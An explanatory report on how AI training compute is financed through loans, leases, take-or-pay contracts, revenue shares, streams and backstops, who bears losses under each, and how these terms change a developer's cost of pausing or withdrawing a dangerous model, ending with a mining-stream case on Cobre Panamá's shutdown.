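# How AI training compute is financed, who bears the losses, and what that does to decisions to pause or release models

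## The main ways to finance compute, and who loses when revenue falls short

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large AI models and sell access to them. Both activities need computing capacity, or compute, which comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), running in data centres with large supplies of power and cooling. Developers, meaning the companies that train and sell the models, rent much of this capacity. Their providers include hyperscalers, the few large technology companies with worldwide clouds, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and AI clouds such as CoreWeave, which buy AI chips and rent out their use. These providers borrow from bondholders, private lenders and sometimes the company that makes the chips.

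Each of these arrangements settles in advance who loses if revenue falls short. This matters for safety as well as to investors. A developer may want to stop training, delay a release or withdraw a model it now thinks is dangerous, and its contracts determine which payments continue while it earns less.

### Why developers need outside money

Spending on compute comes before the revenue it generates, often by years. Someone has to secure a site and a power connection, put up the building and install the chips before the developer can train a model, let alone sell it. For example, CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* says that at the end of 2025 the company had a little over 850 megawatts of power in use and about 3.1 gigawatts under contract, which it expected to bring into service over the following years. It spent $10.3 billion on property and equipment that year, about twice its revenue of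 $5.1 billion.

Even very profitable companies now struggle to pay for compute out of their own earnings. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), by three economists at the central-bank-owned Bank for International Settlements (BIS), examines Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. It reports that these firms used to fund investment from operating cash, but their free cash flow has recently lagged their capital spending. The paper argues that selling new shares is a poor substitute because AI valuations swing, companies have only short periods in which to sell stock, and each sale dilutes the existing owners. Companies have therefore turned to debt. Private credit (loans that specialised funds negotiate directly with borrowers) to AI-related companies has grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, though that figure also includes big-data and cloud firms.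 A developer without a hyperscaler's profits has less of its own money to draw on and needs outside funding sooner.

An analysis published by the business school Chicago Booth puts ordinary unsecured hyperscaler bonds at about $520 billion, finance for particular projects and data centres at about $250 billion, and infrastructure and asset-backed securities at roughly $60 billion. The largest category is therefore ordinary borrowing by companies with strong credit. The more complex contracts described below cover less money but involve the developers more directly.

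### Equity and loans

A financier is anyone who supplies money, chips or a guarantee in return for a claim on later payments. With equity, the financier buys shares in the developer for cash, and the developer has no scheduled payments to make. Shareholders gain if the company pays dividends or if they can sell their shares for more than they paid. If the company fails, all creditors are paid first, which usually leaves shareholders with nothing.

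With a loan, the borrower owes interest and principal on fixed dates regardless of sales, and the lender earns no more if the business does well. If the borrower misses a payment, the lender can seize whatever collateral the contract gives it. Recourse is the right to claim against the borrower's other assets as well. A lender with full recourse to a rich company has little need to assess the chips' value. A lender without recourse can be repaid only from the assets it financed and the income they produce.

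Companies often borrow large sums in tranches, layers of debt repaid in a set order, with senior lenders repaid before junior ones. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre full of chips, with $2 billion from shareholders, $2 billion from junior lenders and $6 billion from senior lenders. Its customer then goes bankrupt, and the data centre and chips sell for $5 billion. The shareholders and junior lenders lose everything, and the senior lenders lose $1 billion.

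Lenders have so far charged AI companies little extra for this risk. Aldasoro and colleagues find that private-credit loans to AI-related firms carry an average margin of 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. Share prices, however, imply unusually large profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate future cash flows.

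### Take-or-pay contracts and leases

In a take-or-pay contract, an AI cloud finances the developer by supplying the use of chips rather than cash. The cloud keeps an agreed amount of capacity ready, and the developer pays for it over the whole term, even if the capacity goes unused. CoreWeave's customers generally buy this way. The contracts it had signed by the end of 2025 ran for about five years on average, and the term usually begins either on a fixed date or when CoreWeave delivers the capacity. If the developer stops paying, the AI cloud can normally sue for what the contract promised and rent the chips to somebody else. How much it recovers depends on the developer's solvency and the rental market at the time.

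A multi-year contract to rent compute does not always commit both sides for the full term. According to a SpaceX share prospectus quoted in Willison (2026), either side may end Anthropic's multi-year rental on 90 days' notice.

A lease through a special purpose vehicle (SPV) puts another company between the tenant and the lenders. The SPV is set up for one transaction and holds its assets, contracts and debt. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the common form, in which sponsors put in equity, often with the future tenant as a minority owner. The SPV then borrows from private credit funds and other institutions, and builds or buys the data centre. The tenant signs a long lease or agrees to buy the capacity, and may add guarantees. The SPV uses the tenant's rent to pay the interest and repay the debt.

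If the tenant defaults, the SPV's lenders can claim the building, the equipment and the rent due under the lease. They can claim the tenant's other assets only as far as the lease and any guarantee allow. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the tenant takes on a burden similar to the debt, while most of the debt stays off its balance sheet.

Others now study a 2025 joint venture between Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl as a model. The venture, for a data centre in Louisiana, raised over $27 billion of debt on a lease of only four years, with options to renew and a residual-value guarantee, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *GPU infrastructure* (2026). Under such a guarantee, the guarantor pays the difference if the asset is worth less than an agreed sum when the tenant leaves. This protection makes a short lease acceptable to lenders whose loans run much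 longer.

### Why lenders ask for an offtake

An offtake is a customer's commitment to buy a facility's capacity. Lenders want one because chips are awkward collateral. By the time a lender has seized a cluster of GPUs, newer ones may do the same work with less electricity. A creditworthy customer with a five-year commitment, by contrast, pays every month. *AI Compute Infrastructure*, from the credit-rating agency KBRA, similarly says that the quality of the debt depends less on the hardware alone than on how durable the cash flow is.

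Law firms, whose partners advise on these deals, describe the practice in the most detail. They see contracts that outsiders don't, but they also have a commercial interest in more such deals getting done. Clifford Chance explains that data centre operators borrow against future GPU rents to buy the GPUs that will earn them. The offtake contract, in which a customer commits to renting the GPUs, therefore has to satisfy the lender before any chips arrive. The firm's partners describe banks reviewing and changing contract terms while the parties are still negotiating them.

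The bank looks for a customer with a strong credit rating and a contract that outlasts the loan and gives the customer few rights to terminate. The lawyers check whether the customer may terminate for convenience, meaning without giving a reason. They also check service credits, which are deductions the customer can make when the service falls below the agreed standard. According to Clifford Chance, these credits can weaken what looks like a solid take-or-pay commitment, and bad enough performance may give the customer a right to terminate. The firm says there is no settled market standard because deals of this type did not exist 18 to 24 months earlier.

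Lenders also plan for what happens if a party to the deal fails. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), another law firm's note, lists control over the account that receives revenue, a right to cure the borrower's breaches, and "step-in" rights, which let the lender take over the project's contracts and bring in a new operator. The new operator would also need access to the software and data to run the chips and earn revenue.

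In Western Europe, however, lenders increasingly finance sites with a power connection before any customer has signed, according to Clifford Chance. Permits are hard to get there and power is scarce, so a site has value even without a customer. A GPU cluster gives lenders much less of this protection.

A developer that might one day want to pause could ask for a clause that lets it stop paying during a safety stoppage. The lender would see this as one more way out of the contract, and would either resist it or charge for it.

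### Revenue shares, streams, prepayments and backstops

A revenue share, or royalty, gives the financier a fixed percentage of sales in exchange for money or services now. If sales stop, the financier is paid nothing until they resume. If the developer goes bankrupt, the financier may have little more than a claim for its unpaid share of past sales, unless the contract adds a minimum payment or collateral.

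A financier repaid out of revenue depends on sales that the developer controls. In *TokenBank* (2026), Nexilume Research, a company group proposing financial contracts for AI services, cites work by Clarke and colleagues, who found that firms repaying loans from their sales on a platform could delay repayment by moving transactions to other payment channels. It also cites Cachon and Lariviere, who showed that revenue sharing can align two businesses' interests but may fail to when sales depend on costly effort by the seller, because the seller pays for the effort and keeps only part of the resulting revenue.

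A stream is similar to a royalty, but the financier receives goods rather than money. The financier pays a large sum upfront for the right to buy a percentage of future output at a low preset price, then resells that output at the market price and keeps the difference. Mining companies raise money this way. A stream on compute would deliver chip-hours, and a stream on a model would deliver use of the model. The financier receives only what the operator produces, so its protection against a shutdown depends on the contract's terms on refunds and collateral.

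A customer that prepays finances its supplier by paying now for a stated quantity of goods or services to be delivered later. A customer that has prepaid a developer can demand the service or, where the contract allows, a refund. If the developer fails before delivering, the customer usually ranks with the unsecured creditors. Developers also prepay for compute. CoreWeave attributes the growth of its operating cash flow in 2025 mainly to upfront payments under customer contracts. *TokenBank* distinguishes a prepaid balance, which the holder can spend on the service, from a revenue right, which pays the holder money but gives no access to the service.

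In a backstop, a third party promises to cover payments or losses, up to a limit, if the first payer fails to pay. The third party may never have to pay anything, and in return for the promise it may receive a fee or simply more business. If it does pay, it can usually try to recover the money from the party that defaulted. Clifford Chance mentions Google's backstop for the lease payments of Fluidstack, an AI cloud, and suggests that one purpose may be to encourage such companies to use Google's chips. In some deals, chip manufacturers also guarantee part of the rent on GPUs. This exposes them to a slump in two ways, because orders for new chips would fall at about the same time as lenders called on the guarantee.

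Compute is mostly financed through take-or-pay contracts and leases. True royalties and streams on a developer's model revenue are rare, and OpenAI's revenue share with Microsoft is the prominent exception. The evidence for this comes from practitioners' descriptions, not a count of deals. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner sorts compute financing into three types: project finance backed by fixed capacity payments, structured finance backed by pools of leases and resale values, and corporate credit backed by a company's own promise to pay. None of them includes royalties or streams. CoreWeave also earns most of its revenue from committed contracts, though it is only one company.

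### What can go wrong

People in finance use "downside risk" for all the ways an investment can do worse than expected. For compute, it helps to separate six of these risks, because a single contract can leave each one with a different party.

Weak demand means that customers buy less than the developer or the AI cloud planned for. There was little sign of it in the summer of 2026. CoreWeave called its near-term capacity "effectively sold out" and reported a backlog of $104 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*. But a backlog consists of promised purchases, which customers may fail to make. Take-or-pay terms move the risk of weak demand from the AI cloud to the developer, but the AI cloud still bears losses if the developer's own sales fall so far that it defaults. The AI cloud also keeps some of the risk even without a default.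 CoreWeave, for example, rents many of its buildings on multi-year leases of fixed size, and it expects to sign power contracts for new sites before it has customers for them.

Falling rental prices cause harm even when every chip is in use. A developer with a fixed-price contract pays more than a rival who rents later, and once the contract ends, the owner earns less from the chips. For KBRA (2026), the central credit question is whether customers would keep using the capacity at an attractive price after the original term. If a loan runs for five years and the customer's contract for four, the last year's repayments depend on whether the capacity can still be rented out at such a price.

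A related risk is that the chips themselves lose most of their resale value. KBRA's *AI Compute Financings* points out that a well-placed data centre with access to scarce power can stay valuable for decades, while a cluster that still works perfectly may lose its value much faster because newer chips compute more per watt. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner is a little more hopeful, suggesting that older chips may still earn money running finished models or making small adjustments to them, if price and power use permit.

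Late construction delays everyone's income. SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave’s stock wavers on data center delay and lower revenue forecast* (2025) reports that in November 2025 CoreWeave gave a weak revenue forecast and disclosed that an outside company had fallen behind on a key data centre. If the customer's term starts only on delivery, the AI cloud collects no rent until then, but interest keeps accruing on money it has already borrowed. The developer can't train on the delayed chips until they are delivered. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wants Anthropic's prospectus to state the financial consequences if its contracted projects arrive late.

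A counterparty defaults when it fails to pay or deliver as agreed. This does the most damage when one customer provides most of a company's income. At the start of 2025, a single customer accounted for 85% of CoreWeave's backlog, but by the end of the year no customer accounted for more than 35%.

The last case is a stoppage for safety reasons, which may be a training pause, a release delay (the developer holds back a finished model) or the withdrawal of a model already on the market. The Morningstar analyst treats misbehaving AI as an operational risk that grows as models gain autonomy and access to real systems, with consequences that include legal liability and tighter regulation. Neither law firm discusses who pays under a compute contract during such a stoppage. The ordinary logic of these contracts suggests that the developer still owes rent unless the contract provides otherwise. A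 customer may withhold payment when the supplier's service falls short, but when the developer itself chooses to stop, the chips still work and the supplier is still ready to provide them.

The table shows who bears each of the six risks under the simplest form of each instrument. Where a cell lists parties in order, they take losses in that order. The entries in the last column are inferences from how the contracts work.

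| Instrument | Weak demand | Falling rental prices | Chips lose resale value | Late construction | Default by the party that owes payment or delivery | Safety stoppage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equity in the developer | Shareholders | Shareholders, if the developer owns chips or has fixed its rent | Shareholders, if the developer owns chips | Shareholders | Shareholders, before any creditor | Shareholders |
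| Loan to the developer | Developer | Developer, if it owns chips or has fixed its rent | Developer; after a default, a lender with chips as collateral | Developer | Lender, less what it recovers | Developer |
| Take-or-pay contract | Developer | Developer during the term, AI cloud afterwards | AI cloud, then its lenders | AI cloud loses rent, developer loses time | AI cloud, then its lenders | Developer |
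| Lease through an SPV | Tenant | Tenant during the lease, SPV afterwards | SPV's shareholders, then its lenders, unless someone has guaranteed the value | SPV, unless the tenant has guaranteed completion | SPV's shareholders, then its lenders | Tenant |
| Revenue share | Developer and financier | Chip owner, or developer with a fixed rent | Chip owner | Both, if sales start later | Financier | Both, if sales fall; developer still owes its other bills |
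| Stream | Developer and financier | Both, if the output is compute | Chip owner | Both | Financier | Both, if output falls |
| Prepayment to the developer | Customer, if it needs less than it bought | Chip owner, or developer with a fixed rent | Chip owner | Customer waits | Customer | Customer waits, unless it can claim a refund |
| Backstop | Guarantor, only if the payer defaults | Guarantor, only if the payer defaults | Guarantor, only if the promise covers resale value | Depends on the wording | Guarantor up to its limit, then the lender | Guarantor, only if the payer defaults |

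## How each kind of claim changes the cost of a pause

A developer that takes a dangerous model off the market loses money under any contract, but how much depends on the kind of claim its financier holds. The following example and its numbers are hypothetical.

A developer earns 100 a month from a single model. It spends 20 a month on running costs, such as customer support and payment fees, which stop when it isn't selling. Four financiers offer to fund the chips it needs. Their terms differ, but each contract costs the developer 30 a month in normal times and leaves it a profit of 50.

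- With a fixed lease, the developer pays 30 a month.
- With a revenue share, it pays 30% of its sales.
- With a stream, the financier buys 40% of the output at a quarter of the market price. It pays 10 for output worth 40, so the contract costs the developer 30.
- With a prepayment, the financier has already paid for output worth 30 a month. The developer delivers this output for no further cash and sells the other 70.

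Now the developer finds a serious fault and withdraws the model for a month. It has no sales and no running costs.

| Contract | Developer's cash, normal month | Developer's cash, month without sales | Financier's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed lease | 50 | -30 | 0, while the developer can pay |
| Revenue share | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Stream | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Prepayment | 50 | 0, and it owes output worth 30 | 0 if the output comes later, 30 if it never comes |

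In a pause, the developer and financier together lose 80, which is the 100 of missing sales minus the 20 saved in running costs. The developer bears the whole loss under the lease, but the financier bears 30 of it under the revenue share and the stream.

The prepayment is harder to classify because the developer still owes the output. If its chips are fully booked when sales resume, each unit it delivers late takes the place of a new sale, and the paused month costs it 80. If it has spare capacity, late delivery adds only 6 in running costs, bringing the total to 56. A right to a refund would turn the undelivered output into a cash bill of 30, like the rent.

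A revenue share can also protect the developer less than it does in the table, because some contracts run until the financier has received a fixed total. Under those contracts, a month without sales postpones the payment of 30 instead of cancelling it.

### The general formula

Let r be the monthly revenue that a stoppage removes, v the costs the developer avoids by stopping, ρ the financier's share of revenue and F the fixed payment. A developer that carries on has (1 − ρ)r − v − F at the end of the month. One that stops has −F. The difference is the cost of the halt:

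**(1 − ρ)r − v**

With the lease, ρ is zero and the halt costs 100 − 20 = 80. With the revenue share, ρ is 0.3 and the halt costs 70 − 20 = 50. The halt also costs 50 with the stream, because the financier takes 40% of output at a 75% discount, which makes ρ 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

F doesn't affect the cost of a pause because the developer owes it either way. If the rent doubled to 60, normal profit would fall to 20 and the developer would lose 60 in a month without sales, but the pause would still cost 80. So a developer with plenty of cash has as much reason to pause at the higher rent as at the lower one.

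Long commitments can still make a pause more expensive. Suppose the developer rented the same chips by the hour, again for 30 a month. It could then stop paying for them when it stopped selling, so v would be 50 and a halt would cost 50. Signing the lease raises that to 80 by turning an avoidable cost into a fixed one. This matters when the developer is deciding whether to sign. Afterwards, the rent affects its decision to pause only through the risk that it runs out of cash.

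### How long a developer can afford to stop

A developer with no income can pause for as long as its cash reserve covers the bills it must keep paying. Suppose the developer also has a reserve of 180 and salaries of 15 a month that it won't cut, which reduce its normal profit to 35. It can pause for four months with the lease, when it pays out 45 a month, and for twelve with the revenue share or the stream, when it pays out only 15. The prepayment also allows twelve months, or four if the customer can demand refunds.

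A developer can't safely use the whole reserve, though. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), a founding paper on conflicts between a company's owners and its lenders, notes that bonds commonly carry clauses on dividends, further borrowing and working capital. If a lender required the leaseholder in the example to hold at least 90 in cash, the leaseholder would breach that clause after two months.

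Customers may also come back slowly. If sales restart at half their old level, the developer with a lease still loses 5 a month after rent, salaries and running costs, while the one with a revenue share makes 10. The developer with the lease therefore needs enough cash left when it restarts to cover those losses. When it finds the fault, it may not know whether the repair will take three weeks or six months, so having little cash can discourage it from pausing at all.

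Real developers also depend on money they haven't raised yet. A September 2026 Reuters analysis, reported in Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, points out that OpenAI needs funding to pay for compute, and that each new capability can help justify the next funding round, infrastructure investment or stock-market listing. So a pause could shrink the reserve when the developer most needs it. This pressure exists even if shareholders provide all the new money.

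### Published arguments that debt makes slowing down harder

Several authors have argued that the money already committed pushes developers to keep going. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. It argues that capital "bets on speed", that nobody can take back what is already built, and that investors therefore won't let the companies slow down. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) similarly lists among the weaknesses of AI finance debt pressure and pressure to speed up automation so that earlier investments look justified.

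The formula supports only part of this. Money that a solvent developer has already spent, or must pay whether or not it pauses, gives it no reason to continue. The argument is stronger for companies that are short of cash or about to raise more from investors, and Rosenbacke and colleagues mention Anthropic's planned listing. To estimate how much pressure the commitments create, we need to know their payment dates and exit rights and the developer's reserves, as well as their size.

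Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) argues that collective restraint becomes harder with every new data centre. Companies have a strong incentive to keep expensive chips busy once they are running, and a slowdown could disrupt loan repayments, chip orders, power agreements and construction. The argument seems plausible for a slowdown imposed by governments, since each new project adds lenders and suppliers who would lose from it and might lobby against it. Their lobbying could matter even if none of them could overrule the developer.

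All these arguments are about incentives. A documented case of a developer that wanted to stop but kept going because of its debts would be much better evidence.

### Why a cheaper pause can still leave a developer less careful

A revenue share makes stopping cheaper, which seems to make it the safer contract, but its holder gains whenever sales rise and pays none of the costs of raising them. Suppose a new release would add 10 to monthly sales but require 12 in running costs and safeguards. The developer would keep 7 of the new sales and lose 5 overall, while the financier would gain 3.

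Two contracts with the same revenue share can therefore have opposite effects on safety, depending on the financier's control rights. If the financier has none, the developer decides, and the revenue share makes this release less attractive to the developer. A financier with a board seat, a veto over withdrawals or a clause that obliges the developer to maximise sales could push for the release anyway.

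Revenue sharing is known to discourage costly effort by the seller, and that includes effort to prevent a pause. The developer's reward for avoiding a pause is the amount the pause would have cost it, (1 − ρ)r − v. Suppose a safety measure costing 60 would avoid a month's withdrawal. A developer with a lease would save 80 by avoiding the withdrawal, so it should buy the measure. A developer with a revenue share would save only 50, so it wouldn't, even though the two parties together would still save 80.

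Tchuente Mondjo (2026), in *Revenue-Sharing as Infrastructure*, derives this weakness in a model of app makers who get free use of an AI platform in return for a share α of their revenue. An app maker chooses how much effort e to put in. Effort raises revenue R(e) but has a cost φ(e), and each further unit costs more than the last. The app maker keeps (1 − α)R(e) − φ(e), so it works up to the point where

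(1 − α)R′(e) = φ′(e).

The left side is the extra revenue the developer keeps from a little more effort, and the right side is the cost of that extra effort. In the simplest version, with R = e and φ = e²/2, effort equals 1 − α, so a 30% share reduces it from 1 to 0.7. Nobody has measured whether AI developers respond this strongly. The equation also doesn't distinguish between kinds of effort, and a revenue share would discourage work on more capable models as well as work on safer ones.

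### Gambling when the debt is almost too large to repay

Debt can change a developer's choices well before it runs out of money. Suppose a developer has a finished model and must repay 300 at the end of the year. If it tests the model for longer, the company will certainly be worth 320. If it releases now, the company is equally likely to be worth 500 or 100, an average of 300.

| Choice | Company's value | Shareholders receive | Lenders receive |
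| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep testing | 320 | 20 | 300 |
| Release now, on average | 300 | 100 | 200 |

Releasing now is worse for the company as a whole but much better for its shareholders. They keep everything above 300 if the release goes well, and limited liability means they don't have to cover the shortfall if it goes badly. If the company owed only 100, they would receive 220 from waiting and an average of 200 from releasing, so they would wait.

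Jensen and Meckling illustrate this problem with an entrepreneur who has put in $10,000 and wants to borrow $100 million. The entrepreneur would favour projects with enormous payoffs and little chance of success, because the creditors would bear most of the losses. Shareholders hold something like an option to buy the company back from its lenders for the amount of the debt, and an option becomes more valuable as the range of possible outcomes widens.

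Lenders can anticipate this, so they pay less for the debt at the outset, which leaves the owners bearing the cost of their own expected gambling. Lenders also add clauses restricting what the company may do. But Jensen and Meckling argue that complete protection would require clauses so detailed that the lenders would practically be managing the company. How often owners gamble like this is, in their words, an empirical question.

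In this example the lenders are the ones who want more testing. A lender with a say over releases might therefore support a delay if it expects the danger to reduce the company's value, but it has no such reason if the danger falls on other people.

### Why owners may refuse to pay for repairs

*Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers 1976), a working paper that Myers published in revised form the next year, identified a different problem, now called debt overhang. Suppose the company owes 300 and will be worth 280. A safety programme costing 30 would raise its value by 45, to 325. But the lenders' repayment would rise from 280 to 300, leaving only 25 for the shareholders. The shareholders would therefore lose 5 by funding the programme, so they would not fund it.

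In Myers's basic model, a company's only asset is an opportunity to spend I and obtain something worth V. Without debt, its owners invest whenever V is greater than I. If the company owes lenders P, due after the investment decision, the owners invest only when V is greater than I + P, so they pass up the investment when V is between I and I + P.

Myers argues that a clause requiring the company to make all worthwhile investments wouldn't help much, because limited liability protects shareholders from demands for more money and only the managers know what the investment is really worth. A promise can work if the company puts the money in escrow beforehand and has to spend it whatever happens, but then it must also fund projects that turn out badly. A developer could fund a safety programme this way, although the cash would no longer be available for rent.

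Debt overhang can discourage other spending as well as safety work. Myers includes research, maintenance and advertising, and Hu, Yang and Zhu (2025) describe its usual effect as delaying investment. An overindebted developer might therefore postpone both its next training run and its safety work, a kind of slowdown that few people concerned about safety would choose.

A nearly insolvent developer may gamble by releasing a risky model, because its shareholders can gain from the release, and also underinvest by declining to repair that model, because its lenders would get most of the benefit. Both effects fade as the company's value rises further above its debts.

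### Guarantors and people outside the contract

Lenders monitor a borrower because they lose money if it fails. Jensen and Meckling expect lenders to spend more on monitoring only while each extra dollar saves them more than a dollar. A guarantee reduces what monitoring saves them, so a lender with a reliable guarantee has little reason to ask how the developer tests its models.

The guarantor now has that reason instead, but it may have other interests too. A chip supplier earns more when developers use more chips, and a cloud company may be competing with the developer it guarantees. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* that a guarantor can secure rights to the data centre capacity as well as protect the lenders. This commentary interprets a single deal, Google's backstop for Anthropic's data centre leases in Kentucky, and the exact rights would depend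 on the contract. If Brinsa is right, a developer that paused until it defaulted might lose its chips to a rival that was still training.

The calculations above leave out harm to people outside the contract. Suppose each month of continued sales carries a 1% chance of an accident that does 20,000 of damage. The expected harm is 200 a month, more than the 80 that the developer and financier would together lose by stopping. But a developer with assets of 1,000 can't pay more than that, so its expected liability is at most 10 a month. Stopping would cost it 80 under a lease or 50 under a revenue share, so it keeps selling in either case. The revenue share lowers the developer's cost of stopping by 30, but at least 190 of the expected harm is left out of its decision under either contract.

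Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the idea to frontier AI and notes strong evidence of the effect from environmental liability. Insurance could help, because an insurer that priced the risk correctly would charge for the expected damage in advance. In the example, if the premium were near 200 and stopped whenever sales stopped, it would be an avoidable cost, and the developer would withdraw the model at once. The law would have to require the insurance, since a judgment-proof company has little to gain from buying it.

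### Stopping training while sales continue

A training pause usually costs much less than a withdrawal, at least at first, because the developer still sells its existing model. In the original example, without the salaries, it keeps making 50 a month under all four contracts. But the pause delays its next model. If that model would add 40 to monthly sales and 8 to monthly running costs, each month of pause postpones a net gain of 32 under the lease, or 20 under the revenue share.

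The pause also leaves chips idle, and the developer may be able to use them to serve more customers. If this adds 20 a month in sales and 4 in running costs, a developer with a lease gains 16 a month during the pause. A developer with a revenue share gains 10, because it has to share the extra sales. The stream gives the same result as the revenue share, while the prepayment works like the lease, because the developer owes a fixed quantity and keeps any additional output.

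A release delay falls between a withdrawal and a training pause. The developer has already paid for the training, and it loses the new model's sales immediately. If it has leased extra chips to serve the new model, it must also pay rent on them from the agreed date. The table leaves out that rent and covers one month of each stoppage.

| Stoppage | Cost with a lease | Cost with a 30% revenue share | When the developer feels it |
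| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal of its only model | 80 | 50 | At once |
| Release delay | 32 | 20 | At once, as missing growth |
| Training pause, chips idle | 32 | 20 | When the next model should have appeared |
| Training pause, chips serving customers | 16 | 10 | A gain now and a larger loss later |

A withdrawal costs less if customers can return to an older model. If the developer keeps 60 of its 100 in sales that way, it loses 32 or 20, the same as in a release delay.

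The cost of a pause depends heavily on whether the idle chips can serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how a developer should divide its compute among research, safety and customers, and finds that the answer also depends on this. In a share filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity, but it also warns that leased or dedicated infrastructure may be poorly suited to its needs if they change. Gan also reports that, in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Moving all of that compute to customers would almost quadruple the capacity available to them, and they seem unlikely to buy it all at today's prices.

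Partial slowdowns look cheaper still. Under Gan's baseline assumption, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so halving the compute for capability research slows it by only about 29%. In the example, a month at half the training compute would postpone sales of about 12 and free enough chips to earn 10. The cost with a lease would be a little over 1, compared with 16 for a full pause. The square root is a scenario assumption, and a developer whose training runs need all their chips at once might lose much more.

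Some observers think a slowdown would help developers' finances. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that training costs billions of dollars while most business customers don't use the most advanced models. She thinks selling existing models brings in more money, which would be welcome before a stock-market listing. GlobalCapital's *Dreams of an AI slowdown won't keep the bond market safe* also predicts that adoption would keep growing even if all research stopped, and that capital spending is unlikely to fall.

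These are opinions, and Mikhailov's point about costs needs a correction for fixed contracts. A developer that has committed to pay for chips saves very little of the cost of training by pausing, unless it can cancel the contract, sublet the chips or use them to serve customers.

Competition also limits how long the easy phase lasts. Minyang Jiang, strategy chief at the lender Credibly, told PYMNTS that a company that pulled back would lose ground to competitors that kept going. Suppose rivals' new models cut the developer's monthly sales by 10 in the second month of its pause, and by another 10 every month after that. With the lease, its profit falls by 8 each month and turns negative in the eighth month. With the revenue share, its profit falls by 5 each month and doesn't turn negative even when sales reach zero.

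If all developers paused together, they would lose fewer customers to each other. But they would all have idle chips at once, so the price of compute would probably fall, and each developer would earn less from renting out its chips or using them to serve more customers.

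## A mining stream after a shutdown: Franco-Nevada and Cobre Panamá

Mining companies were selling streams long before anyone considered them for compute, and one of these contracts has now been through a three-year forced stoppage. Cobre Panamá is a large open-pit copper mine in Panama whose ore also contains a little gold and silver. First Quantum, a Canadian mining company, operates the mine and owns 90% of it. Franco-Nevada, a Toronto company that finances mines but doesn't run any, paid part of the construction cost in exchange for a claim on the gold and silver.

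### How the stream works

Franco-Nevada agreed the first stream in 2012 with Inmet, then the mine's majority owner. First Quantum bought Inmet the next year. Franco-Nevada committed $1 billion towards Inmet's $4.8 billion share of the construction costs (Franco-Nevada, 2012). Inmet had to spend $1 billion of its own first, and after that Franco-Nevada put in one dollar for every three from Inmet. A second stream followed in 2018 to cover the remaining 20% of the mine's ownership. Franco-Nevada paid the full $356 million for it upfront, according to Mining Journal.

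Franco-Nevada's *Cobre Panamá*, an entry in its 2026 handbook, sets out the current terms.

| Term | First stream | Second stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upfront payment | $1 billion | $356 million |
| Gold owed per million pounds of copper | 120 ounces | 30 ounces |
| Silver owed per million pounds of copper | 1,376 ounces | 344 ounces |
| Price Franco-Nevada pays per ounce | $457.35 for gold and $6.86 for silver, rising 1.5% a year | 20% of the market price |
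| Price after an agreed total of deliveries | Half the market price, or the fixed price if that is higher | Half the market price |

The amount of gold First Quantum owes depends on how much copper the mine ships. The company owes the same ounces however well it recovers gold, and it keeps any surplus. This gives it a reason to spend money on recovering gold, which is a by-product at this mine. It would have little reason to do so if it had to hand over most of the gold at $457 an ounce.

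For example, First Quantum expects to get about 70,000 tonnes of copper, or 154 million pounds, from ore it dug up before the mine stopped. At 150 ounces of gold per million pounds of copper, it will owe Franco-Nevada about 23,100 ounces. At $4,500 an ounce, the price Franco-Nevada assumes for 2026, that gold is worth $104 million, and Franco-Nevada will pay about $13 million for it.

As security, Inmet pledged its shares in the company that holds the mine. In 2015 the parties replaced the agreement. According to First Quantum (2015), the new version standardised reporting and let the operator offer the mine as collateral to other lenders while Franco-Nevada kept its security.

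Franco-Nevada's *Annual Information Form* (2026) says that, beyond that, the company has little or no say in how the mines in its portfolio operate and only limited access to their data. The operators calculate what they owe, and Franco-Nevada isn't entitled to production figures for every mine. It therefore mostly can't insist that operators move faster, though the filing says it usually benefits when a mine develops and produces as fast as possible. The filing adds that the operator, which bears the costs, may prefer to be more cautious.

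### What happened when the mine stopped

In October 2023 Panama's legislature approved a revised contract for the mine. Large protests followed, and in late November the Supreme Court ruled that the law containing the contract was unconstitutional. Production stopped that month. Until then the mine had been First Quantum's largest source of copper. Shanghai Metals Market's *What Could a Cobre Panamá Restart Mean for Global Copper Supply?* (2026) puts its share of the company's 2023 output at about 47%.

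Franco-Nevada's revenue from the mine fell from $248.9 million in 2023 to $0.1 million in 2024. *Franco Nevada Reports 2023 Results* (2024) valued both streams at zero and recorded a write-down of $1,169.2 million. Because of the write-down, the company went from a profit of $700.6 million in 2022 to a net loss of $466.4 million in 2023, as The Deep Dive reported. The write-down used no cash, and Franco-Nevada may reverse part of it if deliveries resume.

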